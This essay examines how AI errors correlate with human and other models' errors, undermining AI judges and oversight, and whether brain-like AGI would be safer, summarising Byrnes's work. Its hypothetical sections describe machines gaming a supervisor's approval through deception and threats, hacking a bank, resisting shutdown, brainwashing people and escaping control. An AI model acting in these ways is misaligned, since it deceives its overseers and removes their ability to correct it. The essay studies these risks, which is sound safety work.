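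*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined error consistency so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family as right 71 per cent of the time and a more accurate model from another company as right 67 per cent. When a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

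Adding more checkers doesn't help much if they are alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by testing how much one model's writing helps software compress another's. The most different pairs still shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

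Models' mistakes are more like each other's than like people's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from safety work, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. With these correlations, 4.7 and 6.4 per cent of the dangerous items in the luggage example would get through. Groups of three people got 62.5 per cent of the items right, and Sonnet got 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or Sonnet would have got 78 per cent right.

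Nobody has found a reliable way to achieve that gain. The automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two answers did no better, on average, than the better source alone. Showing people the model's suggestions made them worse at correcting it. Without suggestions, the groups were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but this fell to 20.6 per cent when they could choose from a list of Sonnet's candidate answers.

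Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, suggest that results like this occur because people treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a doctor, starting from even odds, concludes from a set of test results that a disease is four times as likely as not. An AI system that used the same results also reports four to one. A doctor who counts this as new evidence multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94 per cent sure, when 80 per cent was right. In their model, the more the two sources overlap, the less the advice helps, and it can leave the doctor worse off than no advice. A machine that relied on the same features of a scan as the doctor would have a large overlap. By contrast, Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person can guarantee some gain from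 a machine whose errors are negatively correlated with their own, meaning that it tends to do well where they do badly.

Replacing people with copies of one system also removes the differences between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If one human-like system replaced a thousand human inspectors, every copy would overlook the same things. But such a system might be good at checking other AI systems, because their mistakes resemble one another's and differ from people's.

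### Seeing more than people see

Being more human-like can also make a system less accurate, partly because it has to make some of the same mistakes as people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the best possible trade-off between accuracy and error consistency with people on the standard set of distorted pictures. The highest error consistency any system could reach is 0.674, and it would have to get a third of the pictures wrong to reach it.

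Wolff and colleagues then blurred the pictures they gave to a strong network. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, close to the 0.43 that people reach with one another, but its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent, which is also the average for people. They think the blur works because it imitates what the eye passes on during a glimpse of 200 milliseconds. It would be odd to build that limit into a car, whose cameras can record a scene for longer.

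A model that performs below the human level can become more human-like and more accurate at the same time, as Fel found with the neural harmoniser. But Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine that outperforms people must use features that people don't.

Machines outperform people at some medical imaging tasks. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* describes PANDA, a system that looks for pancreatic cancer in CT scans taken without contrast dye. It beat the average radiologist by 34.1 per cent on sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and by 6.3 per cent on specificity (the share of people without the cancer whom it cleared), though nobody has yet shown that using it helps patients live longer. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, researchers set a system to find as many cancers as the average human reader, and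 it wrongly recalled 107 breasts compared with the reader's 184.

Some of this advantage may come from detail that people don't use. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* found that, for one type of breast lesion, networks relied on fine detail that radiologists ignored, outside the areas radiologists found most suspicious. Blurring the scans to make the network more human-like would remove this detail. It could be a real sign of disease or a shortcut, like the grass behind the cow, and the fact that radiologists ignore it isn't enough to determine which.

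In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, researchers compared software with radiologists' original readings of mammograms for 454 cancers.

| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 205 | 66 |
| Software missed it | 38 | 145 |

If the radiologists' misses and the software's had been unrelated, both would have missed about 85 of the cancers. They actually both missed 145, which gives a correlation of about 0.54. Together they found 309 cancers, against 243 for the radiologists alone. Software that saw exactly as the radiologists did would have added none. AI and people also seem to miss different kinds of tumour. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only the AI or only the human readers had caught. The median size was 9 millimetres for those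 the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those people missed.

Combining readers who make different errors has drawbacks, however. All 454 of those patients had cancer, so the comparison leaves out false alarms, which would increase if a clinic recalled everyone whom either reader flagged. If a clinic sends disagreements to a third reader instead, its workload depends on how often the first two disagree, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

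### What a passed test would justify

If a machine passed all the behavioural tests, people could reasonably expect it to give human-like answers on similar pictures at the difficulty levels tested. Passing on mildly distorted pictures would be weak evidence of how it would handle severely distorted ones. But Xu and colleagues found that people's patterns of confusion depended much more on how hard a picture was than on the type of distortion. This gives some reason to hope that a machine that matched people on blur would also match them on equally difficult noise, though the finding is about people and may not hold for the machine.

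The number of trials also limits what a pass can show. A machine that gives an answer no person would give on 0.3 per cent of pictures would still get through 1,000 trials without giving one about one time in 20 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On a million pictures a day, it would give 3,000 such answers. An attacker would search for the pictures that produce them rather than choosing at random.

Passing such a test would also not show what goals the machine has, because those come from other parts of the system. A machine could perceive the world as people do and still have harmful goals.

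### Similar or different errors

Human-like errors are useful when people have to predict a system or make themselves understood by it, as with a household robot that takes spoken instructions. They are also useful in software that stands in for human viewers, for instance to test whether drivers can read a new road sign, because a program that could read every sign would be useless for this. Errors unlike people's are better when the job is to catch what people miss, as in reading mammograms a second time, screening luggage or monitoring another AI system whose work people also review.

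For a self-driving car, the important errors are the ones people wouldn't make. Cyclists put on lights at dusk because they know what drivers fail to see, and they are in danger if a car misses them where a driver would not. If the car sees cyclists whom a driver would miss, nobody is worse off. Both kinds of difference lower error consistency, so a better measure here is how often the machine fails when a person succeeds. In the mammogram comparison, the software missed 38 of the 243 cancers that radiologists found, or 16 per cent. For a car, that figure should be as close to zero as possible. The car should also have radar, which can detect a pedestrian in fog too thick for any driver to see through.

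## Would a general AI built like the brain be easier to keep safe?

A car that detects every cyclist is safe only if its designers also gave it the goal of not hitting them. They can specify that goal fairly well, because a car does one job. A general AI would pursue its goals in situations nobody had planned for, so its goals matter much more. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that copying the way people learn would not give a machine human goals.

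### The part that learns and the part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain in two in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of the series that he revised in January 2026. The learning subsystem is the cortex and the other parts that he thinks learn from scratch. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains instincts that genes specify in detail, including which muscles to contract to vomit. It also trains the learning subsystem by sending it signals, above all reward. When a person is short of food, for example, it produces hunger and starts to reward the cortex for getting food.

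On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in much the same way but produce different behaviour because their rewards differ. Byrnes imagines that a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, while a person's brainstem rewards them for gaining status. Similarly, one AI program can learn chess or Go, depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning.

The steering subsystem does its own sensory processing. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which usually means that a bird is attacking. If the cortex learns from scratch, genes couldn't connect that reaction to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which of its cells will come to represent a bird.

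Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives some evidence for the division. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if evolution put detailed instructions there and a more generic learner in the cortex. Catherine Dulac's lab has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards.

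These findings show that the older structures help to produce social behaviour, but they don't establish Byrnes's stronger claim that every human motive, including love of justice, ultimately comes from there. He argues for that claim partly by analogy with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games by planning with a model it had built itself. If its reward were always zero, it would keep acting at random however much it practised. The analogy shows that learning to predict the world doesn't by itself create goals, but it doesn't rule out inborn preferences in the human cortex, which many evolutionary psychologists believe exist. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports the more modest claim that people's sense of beauty or fairness has roots in instincts too old for them to explain.

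### Pointing to a concept nobody labelled

Suppose programmers want a brain-like AGI to care about honesty. After enough experience, some pattern in its connections would stand for honesty, but it would have no label to distinguish it from the pattern for soy sauce. If they trained the machine again from a different random start, the pattern would probably be somewhere else. Programmers have to write the reward function, the code that scores how well things are going, before training begins, so it can't refer to a pattern that hasn't formed yet.

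The brain seems to face the same difficulty. Asterisk's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, when the brainstem has no idea what a scientist is. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, using whatever the cortex is representing at the time. A simple learning rule shows how this could work:

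prediction = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Δ*w*ᵢ = η × (actual signal − prediction) × *a*ᵢ

Each *a* is the activity of a cortical cell and each *w* is that cell's weight. Suppose the signal is 1 when there is sugar on the tongue and 0 otherwise, η is 0.5, and every weight starts at 0. A child eats cake from a plate, so the cells for "cake" and "plate" are both active and both weights rise to 0.5. Then the child eats broccoli from a plate. The prediction is 0.5 and the signal is 0, so the weight for "plate" falls to 0.25, while the weight for "cake" stays the same because its cell was inactive. If these meals keep alternating, the weight for "cake" approaches 1 and the weight for "plate" approaches 0. The thought of cake then predicts sugar, even though the brainstem never learned what cake is.

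This works because the tongue can detect sugar. No sensor detects honesty or good work, so a programmer might reward the machine whenever its supervisor smiles. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, 80 are good, 10 only look good and 10 are visibly bad, and the supervisor smiles at all but the visibly bad ones. The concept "the work is good" predicts the reward correctly 90 times. The concept "the supervisor smiles" predicts it correctly all 100 times, so the learning rule eventually gives all the weight to the smile.

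In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, published in July 2026, Byrnes gives two more reasons to expect this result. The smile is an easier concept to learn, and it comes closer in time to the reward. Good work is only one way to get a smile, and a capable planner would also find the others, including deception and threats. He uses "RL & search" to mean choosing actions by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) or by planning ahead, and he thinks the brain does both.

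A more intelligent machine would understand that its programmers had wanted good work, but Byrnes doubts that this would help. He imagines aliens who announce that they created humanity but made a mistake, because they meant people to eat their own children. People would understand what the aliens intended and still refuse the correction.

Programmers could replace the smile with a trained model that judges honesty. A machine that searched for high scores would then, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples, and might find strange behaviour that the model rated highly by mistake. Byrnes expects something similar from any powerful optimiser that takes its reward from a learned model.

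Jeff Hawkins draws the opposite conclusion from a similar picture of the brain. According to Byrnes, Hawkins thinks a copied cortex would be safe because a model of the world, like a map, has no goals. Byrnes accepts the point about the cortex but replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A machine that does anything useful needs something to steer it, and Hawkins says little about how to design that part.

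### What developers would probably install

Byrnes thinks a machine would need a few innate drives to become intelligent, probably including curiosity and a tendency to attend to people and language. He doesn't think it would need social instincts such as guilt and compassion. He points out that some sociopaths can carry out elaborate plans and understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it, but don't feel motivated to act ethically.

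If he is right, developers could build a highly capable machine without working out how compassion arises, and they would have little commercial reason to wait. They might instead reward the machine for something easy to measure, such as the balance of a bank account. This would work until the machine became able to hack the bank. The machine would also have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it couldn't increase the balance once it was off.

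Byrnes responds to the common suggestion of raising the machine in a loving family in the series' twelfth chapter, *Two paths forward*. He points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with violent results. The chapter also quotes an old essay by Yudkowsky, who argued that children respond to kind parents because evolution gave them that response. Programmers would have to design an equivalent response into the machine, and if they could do that, they could probably make it kind directly.

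A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its "childhood". Byrnes compares it to someone who moves to a distant city as an adult and drops their parents' habits. He thinks upbringing has some effect, since people from different cultures have different ideas of a good life, but that it can't replace the right drives.

### Two routes to better goals

Byrnes sees two broad ways to proceed. In the first, "controlled AGI", developers decide what the machine should want and try to make it want that by choosing its rewards and inspecting its internal concepts. For example, the machine might want only to design a better solar cell without doing harm elsewhere.

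The main objection is that nobody knows how to install such a goal, and there is no example of one in nature. Inspecting the machine's concepts might help, but in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which summarises the January 2026 revisions, Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. There might be millions of concepts, some as hard to describe as a good salesperson's instincts, and the machine would keep changing while people studied it. A company that repeatedly paused its machine for checks could lose to a competitor that didn't.

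The second route, "social-instinct AGI", is to find out how the steering subsystem produces compassion and a sense of fairness, and build similar drives into the machine. The designers wouldn't know the machine's exact goals but would know the process that produced them. They could also leave out spite and the desire for power. Byrnes is more hopeful about this route, because human behaviour provides some evidence that such drives can lead to acting well.

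But a machine would differ from every human who has had those drives. It might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones, no human-like body and copies of only some human instincts. Designers therefore couldn't predict its behaviour just by looking at people. They would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce morality, which nobody has. Byrnes believes that the circuits for compassion and for picking fights are separable, but admits that removing one might have side effects and that other good and bad drives might not be separable.

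The time needed for human company is a practical problem. Byrnes estimates that computer chips run about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if software kept only a ten-thousandth of that advantage, a machine could get 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 2,000 hours of conversation with people, one after another, those would take 12 weeks. Holding conversations in parallel, or replacing some of them with videos of people, might shorten this, but a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip the human company.

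### Sympathy, pride and the drug drip

Byrnes gives a more detailed version of the second route in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), which describes two innate rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Approval Reward applies when the friend's good feelings are about oneself, and over time it produces pride in being a certain kind of person.

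A powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward might strap people to tables and keep them blissful with drugs. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the machine proud to respect people's wishes and follow their norms.

Byrnes worries that this pride might depend on the chance of getting caught, as some human honesty does. A machine far more powerful than people would have little to fear from their disapproval, and one that wanted admiration above all could brainwash them. But he observes that people are often ashamed of lies that nobody would discover or mind. He concludes that some such motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers got the conditions right. Designers would also have to make sympathy strong enough to matter without letting it override everything else, and he doesn't know where that balance lies. The machine might also misdirect its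 sympathy, caring about teddy bears or being indifferent to people.

Byrnes's preferred design is a machine that hates being confused, enjoys understanding things, and takes pride in telling people the truth even when they don't want to hear it. It would advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI but wouldn't act for them. He expects even this plan to fail and prefers it only because the others look worse to him. He assumes that someone has already built a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI and that efforts to pause AI have failed, which makes every option look bad. He acknowledges that the machine's temperament is much like his own, which might explain part of its appeal to him.

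### Would we understand it better?

A common argument for brain-like AI is that people already know a great deal about human minds. David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues made this argument in the 2017 paper *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. They argued that it makes sense to reason about a machine as if it were human if it copies the essential computations of human thought, though doing so is usually a mistake with other machines. They also proposed giving brain-like AI basic social drives, which they thought might be necessary both for safety and for intelligence to develop.

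This last suggestion is the most important disagreement with Byrnes. If a machine needs social drives to become intelligent, developers will have to figure those drives out before they can build anything dangerous. Byrnes's evidence against this comes from people with unusual social instincts, especially sociopaths. But he concedes that sociopaths have some social drives, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys, and they grow up among people with typical social drives. So sociopaths show that intelligence doesn't require a conscience, but not that it can develop without any interest in people.

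*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more optimistic view. People constantly simulate how others will react, and doing what others would like often feels good in itself, even with strangers. If simulating people is closely connected to enjoying doing what they would like, a machine that became better at modelling people might also come to care about what they want. Con artists are a problem for this idea, because they model their victims well and use that knowledge against them. The connection may exist in most people only because evolution added a reward for doing what others would like, in which case designers would have to add one too.

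Even an accurate copy of human drives might leave out much of what makes people behave well. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for others' good, and treats this as depending more on how societies work than on individual preferences. Laws, reputations and rivals restrain people, but a machine that could outwit or overpower everyone would be free of those restraints.

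*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a machine doesn't need human motives to be safe, only motives that lead to safe behaviour whenever it actually has a chance to escape control. On this view, if a machine refuses to seize power, it doesn't matter whether its reason is conscience or something no person would share. A human-like conscience may still be more likely to hold in untested situations, but that claim about generalisation would need its own evidence.

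### The danger of half a copy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that neuromorphic AI might be the worst route to a powerful machine, and LessWrong's reference page gives the same ranking. One reason, according to Eth (2017), is that such a machine would be messier than one designed from scratch.

Bostrom thought that trying to emulate a whole brain might accidentally lead to this outcome. Researchers would learn useful principles from their scans long before they could reproduce an individual, and someone would build those principles into a machine. He repeated the warning in 2014 in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". The risk depends on whether emulation or neuromorphic AI arrives first, and faster work on emulation doesn't necessarily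 make emulation arrive first. Byrnes also wants brain-scanning technology to arrive before brain-like AGI, and thinks it's unlikely to be invented afterwards in time to help.

The ranking is less persuasive now than it was in 2014, because it compares neuromorphic AI with a cleanly designed machine whose behaviour people might be able to guarantee. The most capable AI systems today are very large trained networks that their makers only partly understand. A brain-like machine could still be more dangerous than a language model, but it would no longer be unusual in being messy and poorly understood.

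Mineault and colleagues' roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, answers the worry about partial copying by recommending that engineers study human traits in detail and copy only the desirable ones. This is partial copying too, so it helps only if engineers understand what each part does and whether it works without the rest. Partial copying has had mixed results in vision, where networks have gained one human trait while staying unlike people in others. The stakes are higher for social drives, and Byrnes's doubts about separating good drives from bad ones apply here too. The roadmap is therefore more convincing for testable abilities, such as recognising when one can't see well, than for compassion.

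### How far do trained values reach today?

Developers already try to give language models good values, and the results show how hard it is to make those values extend to new cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on their ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behaved well.

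Training directly on cases like those in the test helped less. It raised the models' scores on that test but didn't improve their behaviour in separate audits, much as the grass classifier did well only on photographs like the ones it had learned from. The broader training may have worked because it taught the models something about the reasons for good behaviour. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging overall, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

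Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about honesty and kindness, so their trainers can refer to those concepts in words. A brain-like AGI might lack this advantage. Byrnes argues that language models follow instructions in a common-sense way mainly because they learned by imitating people, and that this benefit won't carry over to a machine that learns chiefly from reward. He adds that imitation limits what language models can discover. That limit now looks weaker than he suggested in January 2026, since Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer began by expressing surprise that Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly. Claude Code's friendliness is good evidence about language models but weak evidence about other kinds of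 machine.

A brain-like design might still help values generalise, because its innate signals would continue for as long as the machine ran. A person can feel lonely or sympathetic in a situation that their upbringing never covered, whereas a trained model has to extend what it learned from past examples.

But lasting signals create a dilemma, which Byrnes describes in his July notes. If the machine keeps learning from them, it will eventually reach situations where the signal differs from what the designers intended, and it will follow the signal. If the learning stops, its values will stay tied to old concepts while its understanding of the world changes. Human drives generalise unevenly too. Some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't, though presumably they have much the same instincts.

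No brain-like general AI exists in which to compare the two approaches, but researchers could start with a small experiment. They could train two copies of one learning program in a simulated world. One copy would get a lasting reward for the wellbeing of creatures it recognised by a few simple cues, and the other would learn to help from labelled examples. The researchers could then introduce creatures without those cues and see which copy helped them.

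### Should anyone publish the algorithm?

If the cortex does run a simple algorithm, whoever discovers it will have to decide whether to publish it. The argument for secrecy is that the algorithm would immediately make machines more capable, before anyone knew how to make them safe. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might need only a few attempts to add the minimal drives that make the learner work. He also expects training to need much less computing power than most people imagine, so governments would struggle to track who was doing it. In the July FAQ he asks people who are making such systems more powerful to work on using them safely instead. That request is about building the systems, but publishing a working algorithm would help everyone who is building them.

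Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) analysed openness in general. He favoured sharing safety techniques, but thought that sharing source code and scientific findings could tighten the race between developers until none of them could accept a safety measure that caused delay. There is a precedent for secrecy in a neighbouring field, where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default.

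One reply is that safety researchers need the algorithm, because they can't predict what Sympathy Reward will do to a machine without knowing how the machine learns. Outsiders also can't check a safety plan that depends on a secret algorithm. Byrnes's work relies on a detailed public account of how he thinks the brain learns. However, *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his series, separates how the brain's reinforcement learning works from what its reward function is. Researchers could publish freely on the reward function and be more careful with the learning algorithm. The separation isn't perfect, because Thought Assessors belong to the learning subsystem and help turn simple drives into social ones.

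A second reply is that secrecy wouldn't last. Byrnes himself supposes that once one group had built a brain-like AGI, others would follow within a year or two, and perhaps within months. A lead of a few months would help mainly if the first group used it to make its system safe rather than to get further ahead.

The discovery might also come in pieces. Neuroscientists often publish findings about cortical learning, partly because those findings may help patients, and Hawkins's group has released Monty as open-source software. It may be that no single result looks dangerous enough to withhold, and a scientist who held one back would lose the credit to someone else who published it.

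The case for secrecy is stronger the more the algorithm would add to what AI can already do. So far, published brain-inspired systems haven't shown a large advantage from their biological features. Ordinary training helped more than a model of V1 with most kinds of damaged picture, and a plain transformer scored almost as well on puzzles as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Withholding results like these would slow safety research and protect very little. But it would make sense to delay publishing a complete learning procedure that clearly outperformed existing methods, at least until researchers had tested some way of steering it.
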